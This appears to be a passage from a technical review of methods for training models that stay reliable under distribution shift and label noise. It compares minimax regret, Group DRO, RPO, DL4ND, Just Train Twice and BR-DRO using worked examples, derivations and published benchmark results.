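| Predictor | Loss, first environment | Loss, second environment | Worst loss | Regret, first | Regret, second | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
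| f1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| f2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| f3 | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret chooses f2 because its worst regret is 0.01 lower than f3's. But f2 is only 0.01 better than f3 in the first environment and is 0.5 worse in the second. Group DRO chooses f3, which Agarwal and Zhang call arguably the right choice.

The problem comes from f1, which is perfect in the first environment and useless in the second. It sets the noise floor in the first environment to zero. Without f1, that floor would be 0.5, the worst regret would be 0.5 for f2 and 0.01 for f3, and minimax regret would choose f3 too. A predictor that nobody would use can therefore change the choice between the other two. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this could happen in practice if the best predictors in each environment differ greatly, perhaps because of overfitting.

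A spurious feature can lower the floor in the same way. In the earlier example, 10% of the labels are flipped in one environment and 40% in the other, and colour agrees with the recorded label 80% and 90% of the time, respectively. The worst error is 40% for the digit rule and 20% for the colour rule. The floor is 10% in both environments, because the digit is the better guide in the first and colour in the second, so the worst regret is 30 points for the digit rule and 10 for the colour rule. Subtracting the floor removes only noise that no available predictor can explain. Colour partly predicts the flipped labels, so minimising the worst regret still selects the colour rule.

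Regret also does not help when the groups are defined by label, as they often are in tests of Group DRO. Every example in such a group has the same recorded label, so a constant prediction makes no errors. The lowest achievable loss is therefore zero, and the regret equals the loss.

### Learning the noisiest environment's function

Freni and colleagues analysed the choice between loss and regret for regression. Let f_e be the true average outcome for each input in environment e, and let σ_e² be the variance of the noise around it. The squared error of a predictor f is then

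R_e(f) = σ_e² + average of (f_e(x) − f(x))² in environment e

If the available predictors include f_e, the noise floor is σ_e² and the regret is just the second term. Minimising the highest regret therefore gives the same predictor as minimising the highest squared error would if there were no noise, no matter how the noise varies between environments.

Minimising the highest squared error across environments can mean learning the function of the noisiest environment and ignoring the others. Let N be the noisiest environment, with noise variance σ_N² and true function f_N. No predictor can have a loss below σ_N² in N, and f_N achieves this minimum. In any other environment e, the loss of f_N is σ_e² plus the average squared gap between f_e and f_N. If none of these losses exceeds σ_N², f_N minimises the highest loss, so the method learns f_N.

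In the simulation with three slopes, the average squared gap between the first and third environments' functions is 48. If the noise variance in the third environment rose from 0.25 to 48.25, minimising the highest squared error would reproduce the third environment's function exactly, and the loss in the first environment would rise from 16.6 to 48.25. A variance of 20 would move the solution part of the way there. The minimax regret solution wouldn't change in either case.

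The guarantee over mixtures also holds for regret. The same predictor must be used across the whole mixture, so the mixture's noise floor is at least the weighted average of the separate floors. The regret on a mixture therefore can't exceed the highest regret in any one environment. If the inputs have the same distribution everywhere, the guarantee for regret covers new environments whose function is a weighted average of the training functions, however noisy they are. The guarantee for squared error doesn't cover them, because a new environment may be noisier than any in training.

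### Negative reward

A third measure, negative reward, is the squared error minus the squared error of always predicting zero:

average of (Y − f(X))² − average of Y²

Noise adds the same amount to both terms, so it cancels. The average of Y² is easy to estimate even in a small environment because, unlike the noise floor, it requires no fitted model.

However, negative reward subtracts signal along with the noise. An environment in which no predictor improves much on zero always has a high negative reward, so it dominates the maximum. In the example with means of 0.1 and 0.5, when the prediction can be any number, negative reward gives 0.1, the mean of the environment with the weaker signal. Regret gives 0.3, and squared error gives 0.5, the mean of the noisier environment. For linear models with the same input distribution in every environment, negative reward selects the weighted average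 of the environments' coefficients that is closest to zero, which is zero itself if the slopes are 3 and −1.

The prediction under negative reward also depends on where zero lies on the outcome scale. Subtracting 0.5 from every outcome changes the means to −0.4 and 0. Negative reward then gives a prediction of 0, which is 0.5 on the original scale, whereas it gave 0.1 before the shift. Squared error and regret give the same predictions as before once they are converted back to the original scale. Negative reward therefore makes sense mainly when zero is a meaningful default, such as no effect of a treatment.

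### Simulations and house prices

Freni and colleagues compared all three measures in simulations with two to eight environments and 2,000 training examples in each. The adjusted forests generally had a lower worst-case score than an ordinary forest, whichever measure they used for both training and testing. But the noise was the same in every environment, so these simulations don't test the main advantage of regret. A neural network trained with Group DRO did worst, even when the environments were identical. Group DRO has the same target as ERM in that case, so the result probably reflects the network or its training more than the objective.

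They also used 1990 census data on house prices in 20,640 California neighbourhoods. They treated the 25 largest counties as environments and divided them into five regional sets. In each test they trained on four sets and predicted prices in the fifth. The table gives the highest squared error in any of the five held-out counties.

| Held-out set | Ordinary forest | Adjusted for squared error | Adjusted for regret | Adjusted for negative reward |
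| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 1.269 | 1.180 | 1.452 | 2.295 |
| II | 0.525 | 0.653 | 0.403 | 0.485 |
| III | 0.765 | 0.586 | 0.946 | 1.683 |
| IV | 0.785 | 0.758 | 0.839 | 1.004 |
| V | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.546 | 1.063 |

The squared-error version did best on four of the five sets, and three of its improvements over the ordinary forest were statistically significant. It also beat the ordinary forest on 126 of 200 random sets of five counties. The regret version did best on one set but was worse than the ordinary forest on the other four. Negative reward did worst on those four, and Freni and colleagues report that it systematically shrank the predictions towards zero.

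This counts against regret in practice, although the test scored methods by their highest squared error, which favours the version trained to minimise it. The published results don't give the regret in the held-out counties. The noise also seems to have been fairly even across counties. When Freni and colleagues trained and tested forests within a single county, the errors were small and similar from county to county. A few counties, such as San Francisco and Marin, were hard to predict only for forests trained elsewhere. With equal noise floors, minimising the highest loss and minimising the highest regret should give the same predictor, so errors in the estimated floors may account for part of the difference between the two versions.

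### Estimating the floor

The noise floor in each environment is unknown, and the usual estimate is the training error of a model fitted to that environment's data. Freni and colleagues describe a version of their algorithm that subtracts the training error of a separate tree for each environment. But a model fits some of the noise in its own training data, so its training error underestimates the noise floor and the estimated regret is too high.

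The size of the error is easy to calculate for linear regression. With p parameters, n examples and noise of variance σ², the expected training error is σ²(1 − p/n). The floor is therefore too low, and the estimated regret too high, by σ²p/n. For a model with 50 parameters, the figures are these:

| Examples in the environment | Noise variance (true floor) | Expected training error | Overstatement of regret |
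| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.995 | 0.005 |

Suppose a predictor learned mostly from other environments happens to be exactly right in the first one. Its measured loss there will be about 1 and its estimated regret about 0.5, although its true regret is zero. Training will then move the predictor towards the fit to the small environment's data, including the noise, even though this causes real regret elsewhere. The small, noisy environment therefore regains the influence on training that subtracting the floor was meant to remove.

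Estimating the floor on fresh data makes it too high instead. With normally distributed inputs, a linear model with 50 parameters fitted to 100 examples has an expected error of about 2 on new data. The perfect predictor has an error of about 1, so its estimated regret would be about −1, and the environment would not influence training even if the predictor being trained did fairly badly there.

The standard correction for linear regression divides the sum of squared errors by n − p instead of n, which gives the right floor on average if the linear model is correct. Neural networks have no equally simple correction. A network that memorises an environment's data has zero training error, so its estimated regret equals the raw loss and the method reduces to Group DRO.

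Raw losses are also biased, because training loss understates true loss more in small groups, so Group DRO is often used with a correction that adds more to the loss of smaller groups. Agarwal and Zhang's scaled version of minimax regret instead gives small environments less weight, by dividing each environment's estimated regret by a measure of how imprecise the estimate is. For environments of 100 and 10,000 examples, one of their formulas gives divisors of about 11 and 1. The false regret of 0.5 would then count as only about 0.05, but a real failure in the small environment would shrink by the same factor.

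## The case for down-weighting low-quality data

Group DRO gives the most weight to the environment with the highest loss, which is often the one with the worst data. The opposite approach is to identify poor data and give them less influence on the model, as inverse-variance weighting does for repeated measurements of one quantity. Yu and colleagues applied this idea to invariance penalties in 2022. Their method, Regularization Penalty Optimization (RPO), keeps IRM's penalty but sets its strength separately in each environment, according to how noisy the data are and how uneven their coverage is. It also makes the model smoother where the data are poor.

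### Smoothing the model instead of reweighting examples

The smoothing idea comes from *Heteroskedastic and Imbalanced Deep Learning with Adaptive Regularization* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2020), which studies training on a single dataset of uneven quality. A common way to deal with wrong labels is to remove or down-weight examples with high training loss. But rare, correctly labelled examples also tend to have high losses. If a collection has thousands of photographs of cows by day and ten at night, the night photographs may have losses as high as those of mislabelled day photographs. Mislabelled examples should get less weight and rare ones more, so mistaking either kind for the other does harm.

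Stronger regularisation helps with both rare and noisy examples. Heteroskedastic adaptive regularization (HAR), a method from Cao, Chen and colleagues, penalises steep changes in a model's output more heavily around such examples. A model can memorise a wrong label surrounded by correct ones only if its output changes sharply over a short distance, which the penalty discourages. Where examples are few, the penalty makes the model rely more on neighbouring regions.

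### The three-part loss

RPO combines this smoothing with IRM:

minimise Σ R_e(f) + Σ η_e · (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² + λ ∫ ρ(x) · f′(x)² dx

The first term is the ordinary loss, summed over the training environments. The second is the IRMv1 penalty, with a separate weight η_e for each environment. The third is the smoothness penalty, where f′(x) is the slope of the model's output at input x. The number λ sets the overall amount of smoothing, and ρ(x) varies it across inputs.

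A larger weight η_e makes the model fit environment e more closely, while a larger weight ρ(x) makes it fit the examples near x less closely. Poor data should therefore get a small η and a large ρ.

In practice, a sum over the training examples replaces the integral, and all examples in a group share one value of ρ. A group is a set of similar examples from one environment, such as all images of the digit 3 in the second environment of Colored MNIST.

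### Bias against variance

Yu and colleagues derived the weights for a simple case with one input between 0 and 1. The outcome is a true function f* of the input plus noise, and f* is the same in every environment. Their Theorem 1 gives the expected squared distance between the fitted function and f* as a squared bias plus a variance.

The bias is the systematic error that the penalties cause. Smoothing, for example, flattens the peaks of a curve and fills in its valleys. The variance is the error due to random noise in the training labels. If each input value occurs in only one environment and ρ is constant near x, the theorem reduces to

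squared bias = λ² · (ρ·f*″/r − a part due to the IRM penalty)²

variance = σ² / (N · √(λ·r·ρ))

where f*″ is the curvature of the true function, r the density of examples near x, σ² the variance of the noise there, and N the number of examples in the environment.

Doubling the smoothing parameter λ quadruples the squared bias and lowers the variance by 29%. The paper gives the best value as (Σ 1/N_e)^(2/5), which is about 0.10 for three environments of 1,000 examples and about 0.02 for three of 32,000. More noise raises the variance but not the bias, so a noisy environment should have more smoothing than a clean one.

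### The weights and the two passes

Minimising the total error leads to these published weights for group k and environment e:

ρ_k = 4^(−2/5) · (σ/r)^(4/5)

η_e = N_e · 4^(−7/5) / Σ (σ/r)^(4/5), summed over the groups in e

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in a group, and r is the group's share of its environment's examples.

If the standard deviation of the noise triples throughout an environment, the smoothness penalty on each of its groups becomes 3^(4/5) ≈ 2.4 times as large, and the environment's IRM weight falls by the same factor. If a group's density falls to a tenth of its original value, its smoothness penalty becomes 6.3 times as large. The IRM weight also rises in proportion to the number of examples in the environment.

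With one input, the smoothness penalty acts much like a moving average whose width grows with the square root of the penalty on each example. Tripling the noise therefore makes the average about 1.6 times as wide, and cutting the density tenfold makes it 2.5 times as wide.

Nobody knows σ in advance, so RPO trains twice:

1. Set every η_e and ρ_k to 1 and train a first model with the three-part loss.
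2. Measure each group's share of its environment, and use the first model's average squared error in the group as the estimate of σ².
3. Calculate the weights from the two formulas.
4. Start again from new random parameters and train the final model with those weights.

This takes at most twice as long as training with IRM. It also uses the first model's errors to measure noise, which fails if that model has memorised its training labels. HAR reduces this problem by measuring errors on held-out data, whereas RPO uses the training data.

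### Problems with the derivation

*Regularization Penalty Optimization for Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), an earlier draft of the paper, gives the full derivation, which appears to contain an algebraic error. If one minimises the draft's bias and variance, leaving out the IRM part, the best ρ before a final adjustment should be proportional to the density raised to the power 3/5. The draft has 1/5 because it omits the square on the density in the bias.

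The final adjustment divides by the density, because a sum over training examples already counts dense regions more often. This changes the exponent from the published −4/5 to −2/5. Cao, Chen and colleagues also arrived at −2/5 for regression in a similar way. With this exponent, a tenfold fall in density multiplies the smoothness penalty by 2.5 rather than 6.3.

The difference is large in theory. Suppose the smoothing is ideal in a normal group, and another group has a tenth of the density. By the bias and variance formulas, the published weight gives the sparser group an error 77% above the lowest possible, while giving it the same penalty as the normal group leaves the error only 30% above. But the exact exponent may matter less for neural networks. Cao, Chen and colleagues found that HAR's results weren't sensitive to the formula, as long as the penalty rose with noise and fell with density.

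The formula for the IRM part of the bias is also doubtful, because it can't hold for very small IRM weights. It is inversely proportional to the weight η_e, so it grows without limit as η_e approaches zero. But when η_e is zero there is no IRM penalty, so this part of the bias should disappear.

A more basic limitation is that the theorem includes no spurious feature. The true function of the single input is the same in every environment, so pooled regression with smoothing would already estimate it, and IRM has nothing to remove. The theorem describes how to smooth noisy data, but experiments are needed to test whether the same weights help a model ignore colour or background.

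The derivation also assumes that the noise is small compared with the true function, which is false when a third of a group's labels are wrong. The final weights omit the true function and its curvature because both are hard to estimate. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the closed formulas may not carry over to problems with many inputs or to classification, but they argue that the general advice still applies and rely on the experiments to support it.

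### Poor data still count in full in the average loss

RPO adjusts only the penalties, so a wrong label still has the same weight in the average loss as a correct one. An environment with an IRM weight near zero still contributes all its examples to that loss, as it would under ERM.

In the earlier example, two instruments each provide 100 readings of one quantity, with standard deviations of 1 and 3, and the model predicts a single constant. A constant has no slope, so the smoothness penalty is zero. Without an IRM penalty, the prediction is the pooled average, which has a variance of 0.025. A very strong IRM penalty pulls the constant towards each instrument's average in proportion to η_e, a ratio of 2.4 to 1, which reduces the variance to about 0.013. Discarding the noisy instrument gives 0.010, and inverse-variance weighting, with a ratio of 9 to 1, gives 0.009. In this example, RPO would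 do worse than discarding the noisy data, whatever the overall strength of its penalties.

It's also possible to reweight the loss. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) does this for a different purpose, in a setting where each example's environment has to be inferred. It multiplies each environment's loss and IRM penalty by a weight based on how confident those inferences are. Two environments with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 would get weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Basing the weights on a measure of data quality instead would reduce a bad environment's influence on the whole objective.

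### Cigarette consumption and wages

Yu and colleagues first tested RPO on two regression datasets. Cigar has 1,380 records of yearly cigarette consumption per person in 46 American states, and Wage has 4,360 records of the incomes of full-time male workers. They doubled the number of features in each dataset by adding artificial spurious ones. The spurious features followed the outcome closely in the training data, but much stronger random noise hid the connection in the test data.

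The table gives the mean squared test error, averaged over five runs. An L2 penalty shrinks all the network's weights, and uniform smoothing is the smoothness penalty with ρ equal to 1 everywhere. The HAR figures are for HAR combined with IRM and appear only in the earlier draft.

| Method | Cigar | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM with L2 penalty | 29.85 | 64.33 |
| IRM with L2 penalty | 24.79 | 49.16 |
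| ERM with uniform smoothing | 6.90 | 34.95 |
| IRM with uniform smoothing | 6.80 | 34.93 |
| HAR with IRM | 23.87 | 39.30 |
| RPO | 4.35 | 2.82 |

Uniform smoothing alone cuts ERM's error on Cigar by 77%. Adding IRM to the smoothing barely changes the error (6.90 against 6.80 on Cigar, and 34.95 against 34.93 on Wage). IRM does help when an L2 penalty replaces the smoothing.

Smoothing may work so well because of how the test was designed. In Cigar, the noise in the spurious features had a scale of 10 to 20 in the training environments and 100 to 300 at test. If a linear model puts even a little weight on such a feature, the error from its noise can become more than 200 times as large. A smoothness penalty limits how much the output can change with any input, so it protects against this kind of shift whether or not the data vary in quality.

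RPO's further gain is clear, especially on Wage, where its error is less than a tenth of the next best in the table. But this gain is hard to attribute to how RPO handles bad data. According to the earlier draft, nobody injected bad data into either dataset because real records already vary in quality. The training environments were also equal parts of a randomly drawn training set, so the original records should have been about equally good in each.

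There is no ablation (a test with one component removed) for these two datasets, so the gain could come from the group weights, the IRM weights or the overall strength of the penalties. A comparison with ERM using RPO's smoothness weights and no IRM penalty would be useful. HAR's poor results are also puzzling, because it also applies adaptive smoothing but did much worse than uniform smoothing on Cigar.

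### Colored MNIST with damaged groups

The classification tests did control data quality. Yu and colleagues divided 50,000 training images into three environments, each with ten groups, one per digit. They flipped 20% of all labels, so a rule based on the digit can be at most 80% accurate. Colour agreed with the label 90%, 80% and 70% of the time in the three training environments. In the four test environments it agreed 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% of the time, so a rule based on colour alone averages 15% accuracy.

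They then damaged some of the thirty groups by keeping only about a tenth of their images and switching 30% of the remaining labels. The "bad domain" setting damaged three groups, the digits 0, 1 and 2 in the third environment. The "bad group" setting also damaged three, the digit 0 in each of the three environments. A mixed setting combined the two and damaged five groups.

The ablation compared RPO with two partial versions, each using uniform weights for one of the penalties. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over six runs. The results for the mixed setting come from the earlier draft.

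| Version | Bad environment | Bad group | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform IRM weights, calculated smoothness weights | 39.8 | 67.9 | 43.1 |
| Calculated IRM weights, uniform smoothness weights | 61.6 | 54.4 | 50.9 |
| Both calculated (RPO) | 64.3 | 69.9 | 59.5 |

These results fit the theory. When only one environment is damaged, separate IRM weights matter most, and accuracy without them is below chance. When the same digit is damaged in all three environments, they are equally bad, so the formula gives them nearly equal IRM weights and the improvement comes from smoothing.

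The evidence for using both sets of weights together is weaker. RPO leads the better partial version by 2.7 points in the first setting and 2.0 in the second. With six runs and the reported standard deviations, these gaps are about as large as chance alone would produce. The 8.6-point lead in the mixed setting is much larger than chance would explain.

The tests also add very few wrong labels, so the main damage is the loss of images. Three damaged groups start with about 5,000 images and keep about 500, of which 30%, or 150, have switched labels. The flips applied to the whole training set had already produced about 10,000 wrong labels, and about 9,000 of those remain after the images are removed.

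The weights reflect this. In the bad-environment setting, thinning the three groups lowers the third environment's IRM weight to about 36% of the others'. If the first model predicts accurate probabilities from the digit, the switched labels lower it only a little further, to about 32%. Without thinning, switching 30% of the labels in the same three groups would reduce the environment's weight by only about 5%. (This is partly because labels of 0 and 1 can't vary much more than they already do with 20% flips.)

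The ablation also can't separate the effect of the relative weights from that of their overall size, because the formulas set both and the published results don't include the uniform weights used for comparison. If RPO's IRM penalty was much stronger overall, that may explain some of the improvement. All fourteen settings used damaged data, so it's unclear how much of RPO's advantage would remain on clean data.

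In the full comparison, RPO had the best average results against 19 other methods in the three settings reported in the main paper. All but four of the differences were statistically significant. Two of the four exceptions were comparisons with ERM with uniform smoothing on AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random example with label 1 above a random example with label 0). Yu and colleagues attribute the exceptions to the other methods' unstable results, but uniform smoothing was again among the harder methods to beat.

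For all methods, settings such as the learning rate, but not the weights that RPO calculates, were chosen on validation images in which colour was unrelated to the label. This would favour settings that make a network ignore colour, an advantage that a user would lack. The regression tests used a similarly shifted validation set.

### Photographs from NICO

The last test used NICO, a collection of photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts, such as on snow or in water. The published paper describes the task as telling animals from vehicles. The earlier draft describes an animals-only task in which bears, birds, cats, horses and monkeys form one class and five other animals form the second. In training, four contexts appeared mostly with one class and four mostly with the other, and the test set reversed this relationship.

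In the draft's version, the three training environments had only 3, 5 and 10 photographs of each animal in each context that broke the pattern. The experimenters then cut the photographs of bears to about a tenth in every environment and switched 30% of their labels, and did the same to birds and cats in the third environment. This left about one photograph or none of bears in each such context. The bad data in this test were therefore also the data most needed to learn that context is unreliable.

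RPO had the best accuracy and AUC, with statistically significant leads over almost all the other methods. According to the draft, it was also the only method to beat ERM consistently. The result is encouraging because the images are real, but it comes from three runs with an 18-layer network trained from scratch, and the defects were artificial.

### Later evidence

Independent work supports RPO's premise that uneven coverage harms IRM. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) found that invariance methods did worse on Colored MNIST when the classes, digits or colours were unbalanced in the training environments. In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023), 95% of the images in each of two training environments came from one class and 5% from the other. IRM scored 14.3% at test, ERM 16.7% and V-REx 35.1%. A method that aligns the second derivatives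 of the loss across environments reached 47.7%.

RPO's environment weights would probably not have helped IRM there. If the noise is equal and the groups are the two classes, each environment has one group with 95% of the examples and one with 5%, so both environments get the same IRM weight. Only the smoothing would change, and its penalty would be about 10 times as large on the rare class as on the common one.

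No one seems to have tested RPO itself independently. Jin and colleagues did not include it in their two-feature test, and later papers on label noise under distribution shift have also overlooked it. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) describes earlier work on the combined problem as comparing existing methods without proposing a remedy. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) states that no existing method specifically adapts domain generalisation techniques to noisy data, although RPO had done this for IRM three years earlier.

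## Telling a noisy environment from one that is hard to learn

Worst-case methods and data-cleaning methods both use the loss on each example, but in opposite ways. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, point out that research on wrong labels trusts examples with low loss, while research on neglected groups gives extra weight to examples with high loss.

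A mislabelled example and an unusual but correctly labelled one can have almost the same loss. In an illustration from *Noise-Aware Generalization*, by Wang, Liu and Plummer, a model gives a probability of 0.51 to the correct label of an unusual picture of a dog and 0.52 to the wrong label of another picture, so the losses are 0.67 and 0.65.

Leaving out every doubtful example is risky, because some of them can help determine the classifier's boundary. Wang, Liu and Plummer fitted a simple classifier to Rotated MNIST, where each environment shows the digits turned by a different angle. More than 20% of the examples that determined the boundary lay in the zone where a different class was hard to tell from a different angle.

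### Two hospitals with identical records

Suppose a rule predicts that patients respond to a drug if their blood test is positive and don't if it is negative. In hospital A the rule holds for everyone, but a clerk recorded a random 30% of the outcomes wrongly. In hospital B every recorded outcome is correct, but the rule reverses for the 30% of patients who carry a gene that nobody tested for. The gene is equally common among patients with positive and negative blood tests.

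In both hospitals, the recorded outcome matches the rule 70% of the time, whatever the test result. The records have the same distribution, so any quantity a method could calculate from them is also the same, including the loss, the gradient and the model's uncertainty. Both hospitals have a noise floor of 30% error, and the rule has zero regret in each. More records of the same kind would not reveal a difference between the hospitals.

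But in hospital A the rule is perfect, so the high loss is no reason to change it, whereas in hospital B the rule fails for every carrier of the gene. If we want to protect the worse-off patients in hospital B but can't tell who they are, the best we can do is toss a coin, which is wrong half the time for both carriers and non-carriers.

Telling the two apart requires information from outside the records. Rechecking one patient who broke the rule would be enough, because the recorded outcome would be wrong in hospital A and right in hospital B. A real environment probably contains both kinds of exception. Rechecking 20 exceptions chosen at random would estimate the share that were recorded wrongly, with a standard error of at most 11 percentage points.

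If the gene leaves some trace in the inputs, for example in a scan, the two hospitals' data differ in principle, but a finite training set may still not be enough to tell which is which. Every scan is different, so some function of the pixels picks out exactly the exceptions, whether they are a real group or a clerk's mistakes. A method that can't recheck labels therefore has to assume something about how real groups differ from errors.

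### Comparing an example with other environments

Wang, Liu and Plummer's method, Domain Labels for Noise Detection (DL4ND), takes its outside information from the other environments. It works as follows:

1. Train briefly with ERM or another method. Networks tend to learn from correct labels before they memorise wrong ones.
2. Split the training examples into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster by fitting two bell curves to the losses.
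3. For each class in each environment, average the network's features over the low-loss examples.
4. Compare each high-loss example with the class averages from the other environments only, and give it the label of the nearest one. This may be the label it already had.
5. Continue training with the new labels.

Comparing an image with examples from other environments can help reveal a wrong label, because a mislabelled image can resemble its wrong class for superficial reasons. Most photographs of lions share the same colours, so a photograph of another tawny animal mislabelled "lion" may lie close to the average lion photograph. Line drawings of lions don't have those colours, so a comparison with them has to rely on shape.

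On Rotated MNIST, the experimenters swapped 30% of the labels within four pairs of similar digits, such as 1 and 7. This affected eight of the ten digits, so about 76% of all labels were still correct. DL4ND raised that to 98.1%. A version that compared examples within their own environment, using averages over all the examples, left it almost unchanged at 75.7%. OOD accuracy was 97.8% with DL4ND and 87.9% with the other version. This was a favourable test, though, because digits are still recognisable when rotated.

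VLCS, the collection of photographs from four sources, is closer to the problem of unequal quality. Adding up the published counts of noisy images over its five classes gives these totals:

| Environment | Images | Noisy images | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caltech | 1,415 | 1 | 0.1% |
| VOC2007 | 3,376 | 479 | 14% |
| SUN09 | 3,286 | 1,402 | 43% |
| LabelMe | 2,659 | 1,589 | 60% |

Many of these labels are incomplete rather than false. Of the 1,238 LabelMe images with the label "person", 924 count as noisy, and over 80% of those also show cars. There is usually a person somewhere in the street, but they appear small, so one could equally well call these images hard examples of people.

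UNICON, an earlier cleaning method, treats an example as noisy if the model's prediction is far from its label. On VLCS, the images it kept as clean came mostly from LabelMe, and it marked most of SUN09 as noise. By the counts above, LabelMe is the noisiest of the four environments, so UNICON seems to have selected images that were easy to fit. It doesn't always make this mistake. For the class "person", with Caltech held out, strict selection favoured VOC2007, where only 4% of the "person" labels are noisy, and keeping a fifth of the images gave the best accuracy.

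The next table shows how cleaning affected accuracy, in percent. The underlying training method was SAGM with SWAD, which searches for solutions where small changes to the network's weights barely raise the loss. The averages combine accuracy on new data from the training environments with OOD accuracy. CHAMMI-CP is a set of microscope images of cells.

| Cleaning method | VLCS, training environments | VLCS, OOD | VLCS, average | CHAMMI-CP, average |
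| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 91.4 | 87.7 | 89.5 | 59.9 |
| UNICON | 87.8 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 59.3 |
| UNICON, equal share from each environment | 89.3 | 86.8 | 88.1 | 61.6 |
| DL4ND | 91.9 | 88.6 | 90.3 | 61.9 |

UNICON lowered the score on VLCS by 4.2 points. Making it relabel the same share of every environment recovered two-thirds of that loss, which suggests that it had mostly been misclassifying whole environments as noise. DL4ND avoided this loss, but it scored only 0.8 points higher on VLCS than no cleaning, and the published figures have no error margins.

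The evidence for comparing examples across environments is also mixed. On CHAMMI-CP, a version of DL4ND that compared examples within their own environment had higher OOD accuracy (49.0% against 47.3%), although it was 8 points worse in the training environments.

DL4ND also failed in some tests on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs in which each camera location is an environment. With 20% of labels swapped between similar animals, adding DL4ND to ERM++, a carefully tuned version of ERM, lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 73.0% in the training environments and from 45.0% to 43.2% in the new one. Adding it to SAGM lowered accuracy in the training environments by about a point but raised it in the new environment from 40.4% to 43.5%. With SAGM, relabelling after 1,200 training steps raised the average of the two accuracies, but relabelling after 1,000 or 1,500 steps left it the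 same as without DL4ND. Results were better at 40% noise, where adding DL4ND to ERM++ raised accuracy in the new environment from 30.6% to 37.5%.

The method assumes that an image has the same correct label in every environment and that the low-loss examples show what the class looks like. Hospital B breaks the first assumption. If the other hospitals had no carriers of the gene, relabelling by comparison with them would wrongly change every carrier's outcome label, reducing the share of correct labels from 100% to 70%.

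Colored MNIST would probably break the second. A network that learns colour first has a low loss on images whose colour agrees with the label. Each colour goes with the same label in both training environments, so the class averages would reflect colour in both. DL4ND would then relabel the images whose colour disagrees with the label, which would remove the only evidence that colour is spurious.

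### Assuming that real groups are simple

Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, does not separate hard examples from wrong labels. It trains a first model, collects the training examples that model gets wrong (the error set), and trains a second model with extra copies of them. This is meant to find rare groups, such as water birds on land, without needing a record of each image's background.

Suppose 5% of the birds stand on the unusual background for their kind, and the first model predicts from the background alone. With 20% of labels flipped, the error set contains the correctly labelled birds on unusual backgrounds, which are 4% of the data, and the mislabelled birds on usual ones, which are 19%. So 83% of the error set is mislabelled. The table shows this calculation alongside the accuracies that Oh and colleagues measured on Waterbirds, all in percent.

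| | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels in the error set, calculated | 0 | 68 | 83 | 89 |
| ERM, worst-group accuracy | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Just Train Twice, worst-group accuracy | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Just Train Twice, average accuracy | 86.5 | 67.0 | 13.5 | 10.7 |

An average accuracy of 10.7% on a task with two classes means the second model usually predicted the wrong class. At 20% noise, birds on usual backgrounds have four correct labels for every wrong one. If each example in the error set counts more than four times, the wrong labels outweigh the correct ones, and the second model learns the reversed rule. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization*, also found that Just Train Twice did poorly at low noise rates on MultiNLI, a task of judging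 whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) proposes a remedy, BR-DRO, which assumes that a simple function of the input can describe any group that matters. Training is a contest between the predictor f and an adversary, a small second model that gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1:

predictor: minimise the average of w(x, y) · loss(f; x, y)

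adversary: maximise the average of w(x, y) · [loss(f; x, y) − η] − β · (complexity of w)

The adversary increases its objective by putting weight on examples whose loss exceeds the threshold η, but the objective subtracts a penalty of β times the adversary's complexity. In one version, the adversary is a single linear layer on top of the predictor's features, and its complexity is the sum of the layer's squared weights.

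"Bitrate" is the number of bits needed to describe a group. Naming one of 1,000 features and saying whether the group is high or low on it takes about 11 bits. Listing 300 randomly mislabelled examples out of 1,000 takes about 880 bits. An adversary limited to a low bitrate can therefore pick out birds on land but not random errors.

Without added noise, BR-DRO and Just Train Twice were about equal on Waterbirds, with worst-group accuracies of 86% to 87%. When training labels were randomly flipped, BR-DRO did much better than Just Train Twice on both Waterbirds and CelebA. In a smaller artificial problem, Just Train Twice gave most of its extra weight to mislabelled points and memorised them, while BR-DRO gave extra weight only to the rare group.

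These experiments also used outside information other than simplicity, because the experimenters chose the settings on validation data with group labels. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, BR-DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds (without added noise) fell to about 69%, slightly below ERM's 71% in the main comparison.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* also states that the idea fails if a simple function can separate the mislabelled points from the rest, because the adversary will then give those points extra weight and the predictor will memorise them. An environment with worse labels than the others is such a case. For example, if a scanner leaves a recognisable tint on its images and 40% of their labels are wrong, compared with 10% elsewhere, then "tinted" is a simple group with a high loss. BR-DRO would give that group extra weight, as Group DRO does. The noise test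 doesn't address this case because it flipped labels at random across the whole training set.

BR-DRO fails in the opposite way when a real group has no simple description. The adversary can't find the gene carriers in hospital B, so BR-DRO would treat their outcomes as noise.

### Uncertainty in place of loss

Oh and colleagues use a different signal, the uncertainty of a model's prediction. A typical water bird on water with the wrong label has a high loss, but the model is confident in its prediction. A water bird on land gives the model conflicting cues, so its prediction should be closer to 50%. The uncertainty calculation doesn't use the example's own label, so a wrong label can't change the result unless the model has memorised it.

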